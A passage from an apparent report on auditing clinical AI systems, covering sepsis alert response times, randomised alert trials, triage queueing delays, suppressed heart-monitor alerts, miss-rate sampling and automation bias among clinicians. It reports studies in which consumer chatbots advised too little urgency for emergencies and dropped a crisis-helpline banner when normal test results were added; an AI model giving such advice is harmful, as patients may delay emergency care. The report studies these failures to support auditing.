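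One analysis covered 469,419 hospital visits up to March 2020. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them, including 82% of the 9,805 in which the patient had sepsis. Clinicians entered an assessment for 53% of flagged visits within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Counting unanswered alerts, the median response time was just under an hour. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the visits they assessed. Where the patient did have sepsis by the researchers' later criteria, they confirmed it in 71% of visits and dismissed the alert in the rest.

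When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the adjusted median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they had dismissed the alert or not yet assessed it by then.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of AI in live use, including a second analysis that looked at deaths. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the researchers analysed 6,877 who had sepsis and received their first antibiotic within 24 hours after the alert. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them (61%). Hospital mortality in this group was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the other 2,657 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms.

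This association may not mean that answering alerts promptly saved lives. The main alternative explanation, given in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, is that a patient whose alert went unanswered for more than three hours may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, which could affect survival with or without an alert.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts and 1,000 on busy ones. Mortality is 10% on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones, and the alert affects neither rate. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones.

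| | Alert confirmed promptly | Alert not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts | 80 deaths among 800 patients | 20 deaths among 200 |
| Busy shifts | 80 deaths among 400 patients | 120 deaths among 600 |
| All shifts | 160 among 1,200 (13.3%) | 140 among 800 (17.5%) |

Prompt confirmation doesn't affect mortality, but it appears to lower mortality by 4.2 percentage points unless the analyst compares quiet shifts only with quiet shifts and busy shifts only with busy ones.

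The Johns Hopkins researchers used statistical models to try to make such like-for-like comparisons. Their analysis of antibiotic times adjusted for the patient's age, long-term illnesses, symptoms and severity of illness. It also adjusted for the shift, the number of alerts the unit had received in the past 24 hours, the number of patients it had admitted in the past three hours, and the clinician's familiarity with the tool. The researchers adjusted the mortality figure too. One of them, Roy Adams, told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible.

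Admissions and alerts are only rough measures of how busy a team is, though, and would miss two nurses calling in sick or a cardiac arrest in the next bay. Taj and colleagues rated the mortality study at serious risk of bias for this reason, and add that clinicians may also confirm an alert sooner when the diagnosis is clear. The comparison group mixes alerts that nobody answered with alerts that a doctor considered and rejected, and the rejected ones probably include the more confusing cases. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers also stand to earn money from licensing TREWS.

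Later accounts sometimes omit these cautions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes the TREWS study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, although the researchers did not assign patients to receive a prompt or late answer. The data do establish that clinicians can answer most alerts from such a system within a few hours.

### Trials that randomised alerts

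Random assignment can balance busy and quiet teams between two groups better than any statistical adjustment, but few studies of sepsis alerts have used it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of alerts with and without AI, found 22 studies, of which only one was randomised.

Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomised 598 patients with sepsis at an emergency department in Cleveland (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*). For 285 patients, a flag appeared in the EHR and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The other 313 received standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotic was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against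 22.5). Hospital Healthcare reports no significant difference in length of stay or hospital mortality. The trial cannot separate the flag's effect from the pharmacist's. The pharmacist may have mattered more, because a message to the pharmacy can also shorten the wait between ordering the antibiotic and giving it.

Taj and colleagues describe a Thai trial that compared an AI alert on a shared screen with an older rule-based alert. It covered 574 emergency patients with sepsis and assigned whole shifts to one alert or the other. The median time to antibiotic fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. The more important change, which the median doesn't show, was that the share of patients who waited more than three hours fell from 11.0% to 5.5%. Both groups had an alert, so the trial tested whether a better model helps, and staff there were already fast. The result is somewhat uncertain because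 the groups were unequal in size and staff knew which alert was running.

A third trial found no benefit. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, Scott and colleagues switched on an alert for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, at different sites in random order. The main measure of early treatment barely differed (39.0% versus 38.9%), and the alert had no material effect on time to antibiotic.

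These three trials don't support a single figure for how much time an alert saves. The largest gain came where patients had been waiting three hours and the alert also reached the person who prepares the drug. A hospital should therefore measure its own intervals before expecting an alert to shorten them.

### Causes of delay and their traces in the logs

Once auditors know which interval is slow, they need to find out why. Five common causes produce different patterns, but each pattern could also have another explanation.

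| Cause | Pattern in the logs | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Staff dismiss alerts within seconds, or open fewer after days with many alerts | They recognised the alert at a glance |
| Unclear ownership | Several people open the alert, followed by a long gap before anyone examines the patient | They agreed on a plan in person |
| Night cover | Nurses open alerts as fast as by day, but orders come later | The doctor on call gave instructions by phone and entered the order later |
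| Batch scoring | Scores appear at fixed times, and new readings wait up to a full interval | The data feed also delivers results in batches |
| Repeated pages | Several messages about one patient, of which staff open only the last | The nurse's phone had no signal |

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from receiving too many alerts, especially irrelevant ones. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals, mostly about warnings on prescriptions and reminders of good practice. Sometimes the doctors did not notice an alert, and sometimes they recognised it from its title or colour and closed it unread. One compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Others found alerts tiring because they read them and had to work out what to do.

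Response times alone can't identify alert fatigue. A slow response may come from a doctor who was busy elsewhere or from one who was paying close attention. Closing an alert in two seconds counts as an excellent response time but doesn't show whether the doctor considered it, and some doctors said that even alerts they dismissed quickly had usefully prompted them to think. Newton and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians about fatigue as well as measuring their behaviour. Auditors could pick ten alerts that staff closed within five seconds and ask them that same week what they remember about the alerts.

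Alert volume is easier to check. Among patients with sepsis at the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to assess an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 89% for TREWS, because the two measure different actions at different hospitals.

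When ownership of an alert is unclear, the alert reaches people but none of them is responsible for it. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital that changed who received its alerts. The time from triage to diagnosis fell when the hospital sent them to the telephone service, and fell again when it sent them to nurses' mobile phones. The hospital made other improvements over the same years, so the change in recipients may not account for the whole reduction.

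The time to treatment also depends on what the recipient of the alert intends to do. Taj and colleagues describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerted nurses in two American emergency departments and asked them to record their response. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse chose to notify the doctor immediately. Auditors can look for the same pattern by grouping alerts by first response and comparing the times to treatment. However, nurses may choose to call at once for the patients who look sickest, whom doctors would treat quickly anyway.

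At night, one doctor may cover several wards. If the order history shows that the doctor on call was entering orders on three other wards between 03:10 and 03:50, the man on the medical ward was probably waiting for that doctor to be free. TREWS alerts were more likely to get a timely assessment if they fired between 07:00 and 15:00. In the evening and overnight, clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with sepsis, even after adjustment for how the patients presented.

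Nurses at a remote centre review a deterioration model's scores for patients in 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals and call the local rapid-response team. Mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower, in relative terms, than at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. The hospitals did not start in random order, so better-prepared ones may have gone first.

Batch scoring adds a delay that depends on the schedule. If a model runs every 15 minutes and readings arrive at random, a new reading waits 7.5 minutes on average and 15 at most. With an hourly schedule, which the Kaiser programme uses, the average is 30 minutes and the maximum is an hour. A shorter interval is often easy to arrange, but at the imaginary hospital it would have saved the 66-year-old man five minutes at best.

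Repeated alerts about the same patient distort the measured response times. The man's score stayed above 60, so the alert that first fired at 02:30 fired again at 02:45 and 03:00. At 03:10 his nurse opened the newest alert and left the other two unread. A log that treats each alert separately shows one response after 10 minutes and two ignored alerts, but the patient waited 40 minutes for a response. Auditors should group the alerts about one patient into a single episode and measure the response time from the first alert. They need to decide in advance when a new episode begins, such as after six hours without an alert.

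## Cases the system ranks lower, hides or fails to escalate

Response times and alert logs leave out patients the system missed. What happens to these patients depends on the type of system. If an imaging triage tool fails to flag a patient's scan, a radiologist still reads it, but later. If software hides an alert, staff may never check on the patient. If a chatbot tells a patient to wait at home, the hospital may not know that she is ill.

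### How triage moves delay between patients

Unflagged scans wait longer when flagged ones are read first. Suppose one radiologist at the imaginary hospital reads all the head CT scans, takes an average of 10 minutes on each, and is busy 80% of the time. If she reads them in order of arrival, the mean wait is 40 minutes. If the tool flags 20% of scans and she reads those first, flagged scans wait an average of 9.5 minutes and the rest wait 47.6 minutes.

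The formulas come from queueing theory. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), give a general version that reduces in this case to:

*W*₀ = *λV*/2

*W*(flagged) = *W*₀ / (1 − *ρ*₊)

*W*(unflagged) = *W*₀ / ((1 − *ρ*₊)(1 − *ρ*))

*λ* is the number of scans that arrive per minute (0.08), and *V* is the average of the squared reading time (200). *ρ* is the share of her total time that the radiologist spends reading scans (0.8), and *ρ*₊ is the share she spends reading flagged scans (0.16). *W*₀ is the average time a new scan waits for her to finish the one she is already reading (8 minutes). Flagged scans therefore wait 8/0.84 ≈ 9.5 minutes on average, and unflagged scans wait 8/(0.84 × 0.2) ≈ 47.6 minutes. Without the tool, *ρ*₊ is zero and every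 scan waits an average of 8/0.2 = 40 minutes.

A patient with a bleed that the tool misses waits 7.6 minutes longer than she would without it. The average wait for all patients with bleeds does not show this delay. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate that average by weighting the waits for flagged and missed bleeds by the share of patients in each group. If the tool flags 90% of bleeds, the average is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 47.6, or 13.3 minutes, a large improvement on 40 minutes even though one in ten of these patients waits longer. In this model, the mean wait for all scans stays at 40 minutes, so even a very poor tool could shorten the average wait for bleeds, as long as it flags a larger share of them than the 20% it flags of all scans.

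The delay grows quickly as the radiologist gets busier. The table keeps the 10-minute reading time and the 20% of scans flagged.

| Share of time busy | Mean wait without the tool | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | Extra wait for a missed bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 5.6 min | 11.1 min | 1.1 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 9.5 min | 47.6 min | 7.6 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 11.0 min | 109.8 min | 19.8 min |

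False alarms also add to the delay. If the tool flags 40% of scans and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, a scan with a missed bleed waits 58.8 minutes.

These figures assume a single radiologist who finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one. Scans arrive at random at a steady average rate, and reading times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. Flagged and unflagged scans take the same time to read on average. Real departments have several radiologists and busy hours, and a worried doctor can phone to ask for an urgent reading, so some of the missed cases would be read sooner. The model indicates the direction and rough size of the effect, but the hospital still has to measure its own waits.

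Patients can also wait longer because no tool looks for their condition. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a worklist of brain scans with one tool for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding, but none for subarachnoid bleeding, which is also urgent. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited considerably longer with the tools than without them. In a simpler simulation, the only tool looked for blocked arteries. Patients with subdural bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer at the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, and up to nearly 50 minutes longer at settings with many more false alarms.

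The FDA team reports that real-world data supported an earlier version of the model, which covered one tool and one disease. The team had no such data for several tools, and it knew of no earlier work that had measured the delay for patients whom triage moves back in the queue. To measure that delay across a whole worklist, researchers would need every patient's diagnosis, the time each scan arrived and the time a radiologist first opened it.

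Auditors at one hospital can start with the final radiology reports. Because a radiologist eventually reads every scan, these reports show most of the tool's misses. If radiologists reported a bleed on 250 of last year's 5,000 head CT scans and the tool flagged 225 of those, the auditors can examine each of the other 25. They can then compare how long those scans waited to be read with the waits for similar patients before the hospital introduced the tool. This search won't find bleeds that the radiologist also missed.

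### Alerts that software hides

Some AI systems are designed to reduce the number of alerts that staff see. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) studied 445 patients at four Scottish hospitals who had a loop recorder, a small heart monitor placed under the skin. Nearly all had it because of fainting. The recorder transmits suspected abnormal rhythms for staff to review. In May 2025 the service switched on software from the manufacturer, Medtronic, that hides recordings it classifies as false alarms. Some recordings bypass the filter, such as those that coincide with symptoms and those showing more than an hour of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

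The software suppressed 1,007 of 3,516 potential alerts (28.6%), 887 for atrial fibrillation and 120 for pauses in the heartbeat. Alexander and colleagues estimate that this saved 185 to 218 hours of staff time a year, based on published review times of 11 to 13 minutes per alert.

The study cannot show how many of the 1,007 suppressed recordings contained real arrhythmias, because it reports no clinician review of them and did not track patient outcomes. The number of alerts falls by the same amount whether the software removes false ones or real ones. Alexander and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the software kept its sensitivity, but those tests used other recordings. Heart specialists would have to read a sample of the suppressed recordings to check them. At the same 11 to 13 minutes each, 300 recordings would take 55 to 65 hours, about 30% of the estimated time saved per year.

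Even the effect on workload is uncertain. The number of alerts staff saw fell by 1,752, from 4,261 to 2,509, but suppression explains only 1,007 of that drop. The study describes 12 months of monitoring before the switch-on and 12 months after, but it appeared in April 2026, 11 months after the switch-on, so the second period must have been shorter than 12 months. Monitors for 104 patients also lost their connection at times, and a disconnected monitor sends no alerts, which can make a patient look well.

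Simpler rules can hide alerts too. Suppose the imaginary hospital reduces repeated sepsis alerts by blocking new ones for eight hours after a nurse dismisses one. A nurse may be right to dismiss a score of 61 at noon, but if the patient's score reaches 85 at 15:00, no message goes out until 20:00. Auditors should list every such rule, including any that exclude wards or patient groups, and count the alerts each one withholds. If the software doesn't log withheld alerts, auditors can search the inference log for scores that met the alert threshold but produced no message.

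### Chatbots that advise too little urgency

When a chatbot gives advice directly to the public, there may be no clinician to notice a mistake. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with symptoms only and one with test results or examination findings. The researchers ran each of the 60 texts in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once.

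The tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). This widely reported figure comes from four texts about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, none of the 128 responses understated the urgency. The tool seems to have had trouble with patients who are stable for the moment but could get worse quickly.

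The same study found a second failure to escalate. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 variants without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal blood test results. Auditors can test any system that is supposed to escalate by adding a normal but irrelevant result and checking whether the warning disappears.

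OpenAI had said ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people will bring emergencies to it anyway. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave a more technical reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 texts, without the 16 variants, to six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The error rate on the four emergency texts depended heavily on the format.

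| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies scored as too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer that scored too low had received the "24 to 48 hours" label. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The four-level scale had no level for such advice. The doctor who checked the scoring also doubted that the asthma case required the emergency department.

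This reply weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of how often the tool fails real patients, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Each format also produced new answers, so they could not fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. They have withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation corrects triage errors. They now recommend tests in which the chatbot can ask questions and receives scripted replies, which is closer to how patients use it.

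Other tests found lower rates. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots advised too little urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Across all levels of urgency, 97% of their errors advised too much urgency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so auditors could not have found them by looking for answers marked as uncertain.

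*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* included only five emergency cases. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five to the emergency department, while the NHS's rule-based symptom checker referred one for a phone call with a nurse instead.

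The rates range from zero to about half, largely because the researchers chose different cases and scored the answers differently. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot should therefore test it with emergencies from its own records, especially those that looked mild at first. It can also ask people who arrive in the emergency department whether a chatbot advised them to wait. Their answers will identify individual failures, but the hospital can't use them to calculate a failure rate because they leave out patients who never came.

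### Sampling the cases nobody looked at

Auditors estimate how often a system misses patients by having clinicians review a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Last year the imaginary hospital had 20,000 adult admissions. The sepsis alert fired in 2,000 of them, and a review of those charts found sepsis in 700. The auditors sample 300 of the 18,000 admissions without an alert.

Two doctors review each chart independently, without seeing the sepsis scores or alert banners. The auditors mix in some admissions that had an alert, so the doctors can't assume that every case lacked one. The form asks separately whether the patient had sepsis and whether treatment was late. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' check of their scoring shows why separating the questions helps. Their doctor largely agreed with the AI graders about what an answer recommended, but often disagreed with the official standard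 about what it should have recommended.

Suppose the doctors find three missed cases, or 1% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. Because the sample represents a very large group, the best estimate is 180 missed patients in the year, with an interval from about 40 to 520. If the alert caught 700 patients and missed 180, it missed 20% of all sepsis cases, with an interval from about 5% to 43%.

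Even if the doctors had found no missed cases, the alert could still be missing 1% of that group, or about 180 patients a year. At that rate, a random sample of 300 admissions has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of including no missed case. When a sample of *n* cases contains no misses, the upper 95% limit for the rate is about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the doctors would have to review about 3,000 charts without finding a miss.

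Auditors can make better use of the doctors' time by taking more charts from the groups where misses are likely, such as patients whose scores came close to the threshold or whose alerts a rule withheld. They must then weight the results by the size of each group:

estimated misses = Σ *N*ₕ × *x*ₕ/*n*ₕ

Here *N*ₕ is the number of admissions in group *h*, *n*ₕ the number reviewed and *x*ₕ the number of misses found.

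| Highest score during the stay | Admissions | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 59 | 1,500 | 200 | 10 | 75 |
| Below 40 | 16,500 | 200 | 1 | 82.5 |

The weighted estimate is about 158 misses, or 0.9% of the 18,000 admissions. The unweighted rate, 11 misses in 400 charts, is 2.75%, about three times as high. The single miss among the low scores contributes more than half of the estimated total, so the estimate is still uncertain, and the auditors may want to review more low-scoring charts.

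Cases from the same patient, or with the same cause, provide less information than unrelated ones. In the loop recorder study, 7% of patients produced more than 90% of the alerts. A random sample of 300 suppressed alerts might come mostly from about 30 people, so auditors should limit the number they take from each patient. Weilnhammer and colleagues reused the same cases with 15 chatbots in their 415 emergency trials. They allowed for this in their 95% interval for the 5.5% error rate, which runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. For 415 unrelated cases, it would have been roughly 3.5% to 8%.

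Reviewers also make mistakes. When two clinicians in that study independently classified the same 240 chatbot answers, their weighted agreement was about 83%. If the doctors at the imaginary hospital wrongly diagnose sepsis in 1% of patients who don't have it, they will wrongly report about three misses in 300 charts, the same number they found. A third doctor should therefore check every apparent miss. The auditors can also add charts of patients with confirmed sepsis to those under review. If the doctors overlook two of 20 such charts, the true miss rate is probably somewhat higher than the sample suggests.

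## How often clinicians follow the system, and when they should not

Hospitals often summarise clinicians' use of an AI system with two percentages. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that clinicians follow, for instance by signing a draft or acting on an alert, and the override rate is the share they reject. Auditors can calculate both from the logs, but neither measures how many decisions the system changed. If a doctor has already decided to order an antibiotic when the sepsis alert arrives, the log still records the alert as accepted, even though it didn't affect the decision.

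### Recording the clinician's first answer

To measure a system's influence, auditors need to know what the clinician would have decided without it. One way to find out is to ask for an answer before showing the system's output and again afterwards. At the imaginary hospital, radiologists do this with 100 stored head CT scans, because a scan's position on the live worklist would already reveal the tool's result. The auditors have picked mostly difficult scans, and specialists have determined which of the 100 show bleeding.

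For each scan, a radiologist records whether she sees a bleed, learns whether the tool flagged one, and records a final answer.

| Who was right at first | Scans | Radiologist switched | Final answer agrees with the tool | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the tool | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 86 | 88 |

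The radiologists' final answers agreed with the tool in 86 of the 100 scans. In 70 of those, they had given the same answer before they saw its output. They changed their answers only in the other 16, for the better in 12 and for the worse in four.

Two rates describe this influence better than the 86% does:

- The helpful switching rate is the share of cases in which only the system was right and the clinician switched to its answer. Here it is 12/20, or 60%.
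- The harmful switching rate is the share of cases in which only the clinician was right and the clinician switched to the system's wrong answer. Here it is 4/10, or 40%.

If *b* is the share of all cases in which only the system was right, *c* the share in which only the clinician was right, and *h* and *k* the helpful and harmful switching rates, then:

final accuracy = first accuracy + *hb* − *kc*

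For the radiologists, this gives 80% + 0.6 × 20% − 0.4 × 10% = 88%. They did better with the tool than without it, but they would have reached 90% by copying its answer every time.

The override rate in this exercise is 14%. The radiologists were right to override the tool in six of those 14 scans and wrong in eight. A hospital that set a target of fewer overrides would discourage the correct ones as well as the mistaken ones. Because an override rate counts both together, the rates in the review by Waldock and colleagues do not show whether the clinicians were too trusting or too sceptical.

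An agreement rate of 86% can also occur when a system has no influence. If the radiologists and the tool had agreed on 86 of the 100 scans from the start, and no radiologist had changed their reading of the other 14, the final rate would still be 86%.

The auditors need far more data to estimate the switching rates than the agreement rate, because the switching rates depend only on cases in which the clinician and the system first disagreed. With four harmful switches in ten chances, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. At the same rate of disagreement, the auditors would need 1,000 scans to get 100 chances for a harmful switch. For questions with more than two answers, such as a diagnosis, they also need a row for cases in which the clinician and the system were both wrong at first.

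People who are asked the same question twice may correct themselves just because they look again, or defend their first answer because they have written it down. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after they saw a language model's advice, all on one day, so a second look may explain some of the changes. Auditors can estimate this effect by asking for a second answer on some scans without showing the tool's output. If radiologists correct 10% of their wrong answers on a second look alone, about two of the 12 helpful switches would probably have happened without the tool.

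First answers are also worth comparing from year to year. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before they began to use AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than AI use may have caused the fall. But if clinicians' unaided skill does decline, there will be more cases in which only the system is right, so it will seem more useful than it did at the start.

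### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The harmful switching rate measures this directly, but calculating it requires people's first answers, which most experiments do not record. Instead, researchers deliberately include some wrong advice and measure how people perform.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

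| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages do not show how the same readers would have rated the 12 mammograms without suggestions, so nobody can calculate a harmful switching rate from them. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also be hard to tell apart, and a wrong category is not always a missed cancer.

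AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Some of the harm may therefore come from a change in where radiologists look, before they make any conscious decision to trust the AI.

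Physicians can also miss errors in AI-drafted messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 draft replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts that contained errors: one misspelt a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. On average, they missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

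The results also show that an edit is poor evidence of a proper check. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but at most 45% sent any one faulty draft unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the text but left the error in.

Training in AI does not seem to stop physicians from following faulty advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice had no errors, while the other's had deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice. The group with faulty advice scored 73.3%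 for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the faulty advice lowered scores only on the three cases that contained it, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

### Explanations, warnings and live assistants

Vendors often offer explanations as protection against automation bias. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 advice with 101 American radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one scan. One group worked without advice. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers neither added errors to the advice nor corrected the model's own.

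| Format of the advice | Model's first choice was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no advice | Radiologists who gave the model's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

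The ranges separate wrong diagnoses with a sound explanation from those with a faulty one. The ranked list did worst, even though doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon.

The last column gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians notice and correct its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the model's wrong answer about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the advantage of showing the reasoning may arise because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, though few of those cases left much room for improvement. The 30.4% figure is based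 on only four cases.

Another approach is to warn clinicians when advice looks doubtful. In the June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases, the same proportion as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors that a model makes on its own, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

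In a Radiological Society of North America press release, Dratsch suggests similar measures: showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system produces its outputs, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

Assistants that suggest diagnoses while listening to a consultation are harder to study. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant ran during every consultation but showed the doctor its suggestions in only some of them.

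Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who could not see it also gave that diagnosis in 38.8%, because hard cases mislead people and software in similar ways. The difference of 17 points is therefore a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the full 55.8%, which an audit might attribute to automation bias if it looked only at doctors who saw the suggestion. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

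The doctors without the assistant could not use reference books or websites, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic may be smaller. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the product, among its affiliations.

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians' own questions may have produced weaker answers, but many physicians probably saw useful advice and didn't take it. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics reports that people distrust and override algorithms in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

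Teaching staff only to be suspicious of the system can therefore make them less accurate. Suppose a course at the imaginary hospital cuts harmful switches from four to one but also cuts helpful switches from 12 to six. The radiologists' final accuracy then falls from 88% to 85%.

### How far the experiments apply to practice

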